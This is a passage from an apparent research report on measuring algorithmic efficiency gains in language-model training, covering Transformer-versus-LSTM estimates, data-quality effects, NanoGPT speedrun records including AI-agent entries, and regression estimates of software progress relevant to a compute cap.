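The gain over the LSTM rises by 71% a year for the first four years, although nobody improves the algorithm after year 1. The developer's advantage then stays at 457-fold.

The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. Using historical growth in compute, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same series shows a constant twofold gain, so the growth rate is zero. A study that uses an old reference algorithm can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in a period when no new algorithms were invented.

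Holding compute fixed greatly reduces the estimated efficiency gain, which matters for a compute cap. Forethought, working from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, reports a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but only a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

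Under a compute cap, developers could still apply a newly discovered scale-dependent algorithm at the capped budget and get its gain at that scale immediately. But a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test, so developers may need large experiments to find it. Forethought points out that a cap set at a high level might allow large improvements that nobody could have found with past budgets. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to progress under the cap, and could be too high or too low.

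### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

To explain the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical training budget for notable models in 2023. They reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM, in three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7.
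- Everything else they included contributed 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts networks.

The first two are scale-dependent and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, with the Transformer alone making up 72%. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, omitted inventions, or errors in the extrapolation.

The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction changed the recommended split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training a Transformer takes compute of roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens it trains on, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla and concluded that parameters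 and data should grow at about the same rate. The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because it relied on small models.

With Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP buys the following:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion |

The Chinchilla rule reaches the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. At 10^24 FLOP, where the two rules differ more, it needs about 18 times less. Developers could make this correction only once, and how much it contributed to past progress is a guess because it's unclear how many of them followed the Kaplan rule.

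The total is very uncertain. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, and all trained on passages of only 128 tokens. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. In a post for Epoch AI, the 22,000-fold estimate's lead author accepts that scale dependence probably matters but objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

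Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that distance. If the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485 with a gap between the exponents 25% smaller, and 35,860 with a gap 25% larger. The LSTM's exponent is less reliable, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. LSTMs might have scaled better with better settings.

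As with the chess engine Rebel, the direction of the comparison also matters. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an old-style Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the product of 352 and 3.7. But an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would use only about 230 times as much compute as the Transformer needs to match it. The higher figure is for a level of performance that nobody has reached with an LSTM.

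Some evidence from larger models supports the general picture. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate from the original Transformer paper's translation results that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. One Transformer matched the best earlier system for English to French with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, and another matched a group of earlier networks with 2.3 × 10^19 instead of 1.2 × 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets, which is higher, but not extremely so given that the tasks differ.

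The scale-dependent share may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts networks as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later estimates, a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but in both studies it grows with compute.

The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for a much slower underlying rate of progress, based largely on results from Gundlach and colleagues. It estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, probably amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This rough guess leaves out improvements in data and in methods for handling long texts.

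### Gains that shrink in larger models

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments on small language models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each variant of a given size for the same number of steps and compared it with a baseline.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
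| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They class the first three rows as "compute-independent", meaning that the changes help at every scale. The changes helped at both sizes tested, but their combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept falling as models grew, large models would benefit little. The last two rows are simplified forms of attention that save memory or avoid some calculations. They made the small model clearly worse but barely harmed the larger one.

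These numbers are uncertain because the experiments covered only two model sizes and training stopped well before the models had finished improving. Some results are also inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain above 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, but the reported gain is 0.96.

Counting compute in FLOP can miss speedups like FlashAttention's. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation but moves less data in and out of the GPU's slower memory, so its gain in FLOP is a factor close to 1. Yet it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, which would let a developer with a fixed number of chips do 1.5 times as much training. Such improvements are limited by the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second.

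*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a more careful study of optimisers, also found gains that shrink with scale. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, and tuned each one separately. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

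Many of the larger claims came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made the AdamW baseline up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing models partway through training, because their ranking can change as the learning rate falls. This is another reason to doubt Sanderson and colleagues' figures, which are based on how many steps a variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

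Even careful studies don't always agree on which optimisers are best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranks two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and MARS, far ahead of the rest in a 720-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues found that optimisers of a different kind, such as Muon, beat MARS. They attribute the disagreement mainly to how much text each study processed per step and how thoroughly it tuned the settings.

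Comparisons of network designs have the same problem. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), differences between designs can nearly disappear when researchers tune each design carefully, in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *ArchSpace* (2026) proposes a standard test that would catch more of these cases. Researchers would compare a new design with its baseline at five compute budgets, using the same data, and then train both at one billion parameters to see whether the gain lasts.

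The gain at the capped budget is what matters to a developer under a compute cap. Small experiments could overstate that gain for an optimiser and understate it for a new type of network.

### Better data and better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same set of web text, so their measured gains exclude improvements from better data. Pretraining loss is also a poor measure for comparing data sets, because it depends on how closely the test text resembles the training text.

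An experiment from September 2026 varied both the model recipe and the training data. The researchers chose one published recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The data sets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model. The researchers trained every combination at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and some at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

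At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest data, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest recipe. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44, or a factor of 1.88 per year over six years. Data contributed about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

But the two gains don't seem to multiply fully. When the researchers compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, they measured an annual factor of 1.57, or about 15 over the six years. This is smaller than the product of the two separate gains by a factor of 3, almost the same shortfall as between 7.9 and 21.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. The researchers still consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each data set explains 88% of the variation in scores. For estimating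 total progress, however, the direct comparison deserves more weight.

The measured gain from better data also depends on the test. The Pile, a later collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such texts don't help much with easy general questions. A test of coding ability might have reversed the order. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which compares data sets while keeping the model and training procedure the same, adds that "holding a component fixed does not make it neutral". The fixed settings may suit some data sets better than others.

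The researchers argue that the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down because thousands of chips wait for one another. Much of model research went into removing these obstacles. Experiments with small models can't measure the value of that work, so the researchers argue against concluding from them that research on models mattered much less than research on data.

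If that is right, the 3.7 understates what model research contributed to AI as a whole. But the same research might be less valuable under a compute cap, because work that lets developers use ten times more compute doesn't help if they can't get it. The 3.7 may then be the more relevant number, since it measures what better recipes achieve with a fixed budget, at least if it holds for larger models.

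The data gain might not hold at larger scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1%. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on it after enough passes. Large models could even learn something from documents whose words were in random order.

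Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without filtering might become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP, about ten thousand times the 10^26 FLOP that Forethought gives for current training runs. Filtering should therefore still help at today's compute levels, though perhaps by less than a factor of 12. A compute cap would preserve whatever advantage filtering has, since that advantage disappears only as compute grows.

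The supply of good text may also limit the gains from better data. Most of the data sets in the 2026 experiment were selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can improve results only up to a point. New text from human experts or other models could extend the gains, but the experiment didn't test either. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter for software progress, but isn't sure that either can fully account for the measured rates. Capabilities rose in a recent year although training compute grew little, and Epoch AI considers better data the more likely explanation.

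## Speed records for training a model on one fixed machine

Speed contests show progress as it happened, unlike the experiments in the last section, which compared recipes after the fact. The organisers fix the machine, the training data and a target, and anyone can submit a program that reaches the target sooner. Since every entry runs on the same kind of machine, a shorter time means the new program needs less compute, measured in machine time.

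### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, named after a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, contestants compete to train a language model fastest on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Jordan (2024) set out the rules and a public log of records in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The model must reach a pretraining loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The loss uses natural logarithms, so the target is a perplexity of e^3.28, or about 27. The first entry, in May 2024, copied the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and took 45 minutes.

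Contestants can change the network, the optimiser and the code, but not the training text. Because results vary between runs, contestants have to submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. The recorded time excludes compilation, which took around five minutes in early 2025.

| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes |
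| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

The latest record, set by Brunborg (2026) in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, is about 400 times as fast as the first entry. Brunborg's program looks up information about n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and gives it to the network as a hint.

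### Which changes saved the most time

The largest early savings in Jordan's log came from all three kinds of change: the optimiser, the architecture and the low-level code.

| Change | Kind | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | Optimiser and architecture | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon | Optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| New activation function, normalisation and starting values | Architecture | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
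| Dividing Muon's work among the chips | Code | 15.2 | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | Code | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| Extra connections that skip layers, and smaller changes | Mostly architecture | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| FlexAttention, with much longer passages | Code and architecture | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

Muon changes how the network learns from its errors. At each step, training produces a table of proposed adjustments for each layer. Each table is a combination of separate directions, some much stronger than others. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal, so the network also learns the weak ones. Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it by applying a short formula five times in low-precision arithmetic. According to Jordan, a network trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with the usual optimiser,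 and the extra calculations add less than 2% to the training time.

Faster code contributed little to the overall speedup. By early 2025, training time had fallen by a factor of about 15, and the number of tokens needed had fallen by a factor of 13.7, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. The machine was therefore processing only about 1.1 times as many tokens per second. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimated the FLOP used for each record up to 2026 and also found a factor of only about 1.1 from changes that didn't reduce the number of operations.

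The net factor of 1.1 looks low, since two code changes in the table alone multiply to 1.26. New methods probably slowed the machine down, and better code sped it up again. For example, dividing Muon's work among the chips removed a slowdown that Muon had introduced. The net factor therefore understates how much work went into the code.

Engineering became more important after the easy improvements had been made. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by individual changes in 2025, which add up to 19 seconds from changes to the method and 9 seconds from engineering.

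### Are returns diminishing?

From May 2024 to January 2025, the record fell by a factor of 15, or about 60 a year. Over the next eight months or so, it fell by a factor of only 1.28, or about 1.4 a year. From October 2025 to October 2026, it fell by a factor of 21. Brunborg's record accounts for a factor of 6, and the other records in those twelve months together account for a factor of 3.5.

The rate of 60 includes gains from importing and adapting existing techniques, so it isn't a rate of discovery. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. The first 20 mostly brought in published techniques that the 2024 baseline lacked, and Muon was the only real invention among them. Of the 31-fold speedup up to March 2026, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and inventions 1.6.

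Averaging the gains over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019 seems fairer. Gundlach does this and gets a gain of 1.61 times a year, close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models in their ablation study. Including Brunborg's record raises the average to about 2.2 times a year, so one entry can substantially change even a seven-year average.

In a July 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) estimated the returns to human effort. Before record 19, in January 2025, each 1% reduction in time cost about $200 of labour, or a little over an hour of work. After that it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, and stayed roughly level while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. These estimates are rough because they rest on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's guesses about how long each change had taken, which agreed only weakly with the contributors' reports.

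A May 2026 record shows why progress had become hard. Three students at Yale tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made things worse (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). Normally, part of what attention adds to a token's representation repeats information already there. The one change that worked lets the network learn how much of this repetition to remove.

On the students' test machine, the existing program took 80.4 seconds to run its 1,440 scheduled steps. Dropping 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss above the 3.28 target. The new mechanism brought the loss back below the target but added 1.09 seconds, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%. In djdumpling's view, contributors had tuned each existing part for so long that a replacement rarely beats it, while an addition has no existing part to outperform.

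That view fits most of the 2026 records but not the last one. At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, a sixfold reduction would take about 2,800 hours, more than the 1,650 hours METR estimates for all human work on the contest up to April 2026. Returns to tuning the existing design had clearly diminished by 2025. One record is weak evidence for a trend, but it suggests that returns to looking for a different design had not diminished in the same way.

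### What the contest doesn't hold fixed

The contest fixes the machine for the final run but not the effort or compute used to find a better program. By April 2026 it had 38 contributors, and the top ten accounted for 90% of the speedup. Most of their time went into failed ideas, which the log doesn't include. One of the two contributors METR interviewed estimated spending about 500 hours in a year on background thinking and discussion, most of which METR's effort estimate leaves out.

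Each of the two record-setters spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a full training run takes minutes or less on eight chips, so at $3 per chip-hour, $3,000 pays for about 2,500 three-minute runs. Nobody could fully train a large language model 2,500 times, so this may be weak evidence about research at larger scale.

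AI systems have become another changing input. The students got some of their ideas from research sessions with AI models, so even a record that lists no AI agent as a contributor can depend on AI help.

### Records set by AI agents

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even reproducing speedups that people had already found. In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), an agent receives the program that set one record, sometimes with hints, and has to reproduce the next improvement. The best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup.

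Four of the first 77 records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. One of these agents, Station, found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months, which the human contributors had missed. METR rates all four contributions as fairly shallow but adds that they resemble many recent human ones. In June 2026, the automated research system behind Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) cut the record by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

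METR also ran six AI models as independent agents, starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reduced the training time by about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimated that the same improvements would have cost a few thousand dollars if people had made them. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed little to progress in the contest.

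That conclusion probably became outdated quickly. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect reports testing 18 models on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings and are scored on the number of training steps. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of this gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. The newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82%, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days.

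None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which two agents could read other contestants' submissions. Both beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

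The agents also used far more research compute than the human contributors METR interviewed. The two agents used about 10,000 trial runs and 14,000 chip-hours to reach the 2,930-step record, a 2% improvement. In METR's tests, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better setup would reduce this. Agents that work this way would make progress more sensitive to a compute cap.

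Starting an agent from an old record can make it look better than it is, because it may recall later improvements. When METR started from a November 2024 program, one model's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a later record's method. METR used record 78 instead because no model's output showed any knowledge of the records after it.

### Other contests on unchanged hardware

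Early progress was also rapid in a contest other than NanoGPT. In July 2026, vineeth98, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, announced a contest to raise an existing language model's score on school mathematics problems to 57% as quickly as possible using one GPU. Contestants use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The record fell from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds in three days, a factor of 6.9.

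As with the NanoGPT speedrun, the baseline was simple and the first improvements used known ideas. These were training on less data, which the NanoGPT rules limit, and not storing a large table of intermediate results. Three days is too short to show how the contest progresses once those ideas run out.

Another contest fixes the training time and scores the loss instead. Each program gets five minutes on one GPU to train a small version of nanochat, Karpathy's newer language model project. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had already improved the program when Recursive's system found a better one. On the same chip, the community's best program needed roughly 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match an early result by Karpathy's own agent.

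### nanochat against GPT-2

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), has also compared nanochat with the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPUs for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, for a total of about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after training for 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of 2.5 per year.

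Hardware was not fixed here, so one has to take its contribution out. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total (log scale) | With hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Stops |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% | Can continue |
| Code optimisation | 2.5 | 14% | Continues up to a ceiling |
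| Better data | 8 | 33% | Can continue |

The factors in the last three rows multiply to 100, or 1.93 times a year over seven years. On these figures, software alone would have nearly halved the cost of reaching GPT-2's level of ability each year. Without code optimisation, the factors multiply to 40, or 1.69 times a year.

Byrnes offers the split as a quick plausibility check and says he is no expert, so the individual factors could easily be wrong. The total for software is more reliable. Gundlach estimates that the price of computing fell by roughly a factor of 10 from 2019 to 2024, rather than 6. That would leave a factor of 60 for software, or 1.79 times a year, which is not very different.

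The factor of 8 for data is harder to check. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat on a collection filtered for educational value. Gundlach suspects that better text accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4, and that better use of data explains some of the rest. OpenAI probably showed GPT-2 the same text many times, while later replications mostly used each text once. Educational text is also particularly well suited to the tests, which cover reasoning and general knowledge.

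Some software gains depended on newer hardware. Blockchain News reports that by March 2026 Karpathy had reduced nanochat's training time from about three hours to two on the same machine, partly with a new data set and partly with 8-bit arithmetic. Many older chips don't support this kind of arithmetic, so the switch to 8-bit would not have worked if hardware had stopped improving in 2019.

### The ceiling on code optimisation

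Byrnes argues that code optimisation can't keep producing exponential gains on fixed hardware, because a chip can do only so many operations per second and a number can't take up less than one bit. He guesses that optimisation might make a careless first version 20 times faster, and that a speedup of perhaps 3 times would still be possible even after many months of work.

Better code could do the nanochat run's calculation at most about four times as fast on the same chips. The run used about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP in just over three hours, or roughly 490 trillion operations per second on each chip. Gundlach gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion. The achievable speedup is smaller because real programs never keep a chip completely busy.

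Estimates of past gains from code differ widely. METR cites a calculation by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware. If the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year for seven years, that reduction accounts for a factor of 27 to 41, and faster execution accounts for the remaining factor of about 20. Gundlach compares the cost of the original GPT-2 with that of Karpathy's 2024 replication and finds that faster execution contributed a factor of only about 2.25, though the inputs are uncertain enough that the gain could be much larger or that there was none. Part of the gap between the estimates may come from low-precision arithmetic. Whitfill counts it as a software gain, while Gundlach uses the price per operation at peak speed, which would attribute much of it to the newer chip.

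The ceiling applies only to how fast a chip carries out operations, not to how many operations training needs. Most of the NanoGPT speedup came from reducing the number of operations, so it could continue after code optimisation had reached the ceiling. Code optimisation would still have some use under a cap, because each new learning method can bring inefficiencies, as Muon did, and somebody has to remove them to get the method's full benefit.

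### Do small-scale tricks work in large models?

The speedrun rewards anything that helps a 124-million-parameter model reach one particular loss. Jordan accepts that some of these methods are unlikely to work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a limit on how extreme its raw predictions can be.

Jordan tested one early version of the program, from 18 October 2024, on a larger model. It trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-2's level on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's program cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. The speedup in the small model was then about 3.4 to 3.8 times, so roughly 70% of the gain on a logarithmic scale remained when the model was twelve times larger. The speedrun also has a track for a model of 350 million parameters, where Gundlach finds gains only slightly smaller than those in the small model.

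The optimiser Muon has spread further beyond the speedruns than any other technique developed in them. Many of its design choices came from an earlier contest, the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a race to train a small-image classifier. Developers have since used Muon to train two very large language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of such optimisers shrinks as models grow, but it evidently remains large enough for some developers to want it.

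The later records are more doubtful as evidence about large models, because many depend on settings tuned to a run of about a minute. Brunborg's hints may be an extreme case. A small network that trains for a few seconds has little time to learn which tokens usually follow one another, so providing that information helps a lot, while a large model learns it early in training anyway. The general idea could still be useful at scale, since an earlier record based on looking up pairs of tokens drew on Engram, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But the saving in a large model is unlikely to be anywhere near sixfold.

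## Statistical estimates from released AI models

The speedruns concern models small enough to train in minutes. Training a large model with a 2019 recipe for comparison would cost millions of dollars, so researchers mostly study large models that developers have already released. For each model, they collect a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute. They then fit a formula to all the data (a regression) to estimate how much of the difference in scores is associated with compute and how much with release date.

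### How a regression separates software from compute

An invented example with three models shows the idea.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 10^23 | 50 |
| B | 2022 | 10^24 | 60 |
| C | 2024 | 10^24 | 72 |

A and B came out in the same year, so the 10 points between them count as the effect of ten times more compute. B and C used the same compute, so the 12 points between them count as two years of software progress, or 6 points a year. If 10 points correspond to a factor of 10 in compute, 6 points correspond to a factor of 10^0.6, so software improved by a factor of about 4 a year.

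A real regression does this with hundreds of models, which averages out some of the noise. Any improvement over time that doesn't come from compute counts as software, including better data and more favourable ways of running the tests. The method also needs models like B, because with only A and C, any division of the 22 points between compute and software would fit the data equally well.

A model like B may not be enough to separate the effect of compute from that of software. Suppose B's developer had better methods than A's as well as more chips, and 4 of the 10 points between the models came from the methods. Ten times more compute then adds only 6 points, so software progress of 6 points a year is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10 each year, not 4. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that compute and efficiency tend to rise together. When they do, a regression can attribute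 some of software's contribution to compute, which makes software progress look slower than it was. The chess regression by Thompson and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem because it had no term for anything except compute.

### Halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2024. They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231 of them, though they left out roughly 50 of these so that no paper would contribute more than three. The scores measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. Their formula is, in slightly simplified notation,

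loss = A / (N × e^(g×t))^α + B / (D × e^(h×t))^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since some starting date. If g and h were zero, this would be an ordinary scaling law, in which larger models and more data reduce the loss with diminishing returns. The exponential terms make a model of a given size perform like a slightly larger one each year, and do the same for data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two kinds of progress add up. If better methods double the effective size of a model every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, they double effective compute every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

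In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 6.1 months. An earlier draft of their paper gave 8.4 months. Across all the versions they tried, the median halving time is 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. They summarise this as a halving about every eight months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

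At this rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be a factor of 22,000, which Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for. The earliest model whose training compute was known dates from 2014. The figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000, although few early researchers trained models large enough for such a gain to appear. Uncertainty in the rate also compounds over the nine years. A halving time of 22 months would give a total gain of about 30, and one of 2 months would give about 10^16, which is implausibly large.

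Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for roughly 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in the models' predictions between scale and software. Each share depends on which upgrade comes first, as with chess engines and SAT solvers, so they averaged over every possible order. Larger models and more data accounted for 60–95%, and software for 5–40%.

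The data don't show whether the gains from software progress depend on scale. Of about 90 versions of the formula, a few allowed the exponents α and β to change over time, so that software progress could have a larger effect at larger compute budgets. These versions predicted the scores of models left out of the fit about as well as the preferred version. The estimated gain from the Transformer depends heavily on the assumption about scale. Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a Transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every size, and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain grow with compute and estimated 352 at about 10^22 FLOP. Neither estimate is based on an LSTM trained at that scale.

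### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia is a poor test of models that people use to write software or solve mathematics problems. More demanding benchmarks exist, but most become too easy within a year or two, so a single one can't cover a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and that

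score = σ(s × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken several of the benchmarks, so the fit can link an easy benchmark to a hard one through the models that took both. The unit of capability has no natural meaning, but some examples help: GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available model has improved by about 0.55 units a year.

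To separate software from compute, Ho and colleagues used the relation

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Differences within such a family can't come from better methods, which largely avoids Whitfill's problem. Unfortunately only three families had enough data, all of them Llama models from Meta, with four models in each.

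| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain from software, capability units a year | Compute-equivalent gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6 |

The figure of 6 is e^(0.297/0.168). Its uncertainty range is 1 to 50, mostly because the exponent is very sensitive to small changes in k.

The gain in capability units is more stable and more useful for assessing a compute cap. With training compute held fixed, the central estimate is that the best model would improve by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the past. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take almost two years instead of one. The estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the past pace. They all assume that better methods would keep arriving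 as quickly as before.

Other ways of analysing the same kind of data give quite different compute-equivalent gains. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models together, the estimate attributed some of the software progress to compute, as Whitfill's argument predicts, and the annual factor fell to between 2.7 and 3.5. Fitting compute and release date in one regression gave an annual factor of 20. They also compared models with earlier ones that they matched using less compute, which gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. Short intervals between releases can badly distort this last method. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which implies an annual factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

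None of these results tests for scale dependence, which would appear in this model as a change in k over time. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough frontier models at different budgets to measure such a change. They do list how fast capability grew at fixed budgets between about 10^23 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The rates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year with no clear pattern, but each comes from only three to ten models, so noise could easily hide a real pattern.

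### Catch-up progress of 16 to 60 times a year

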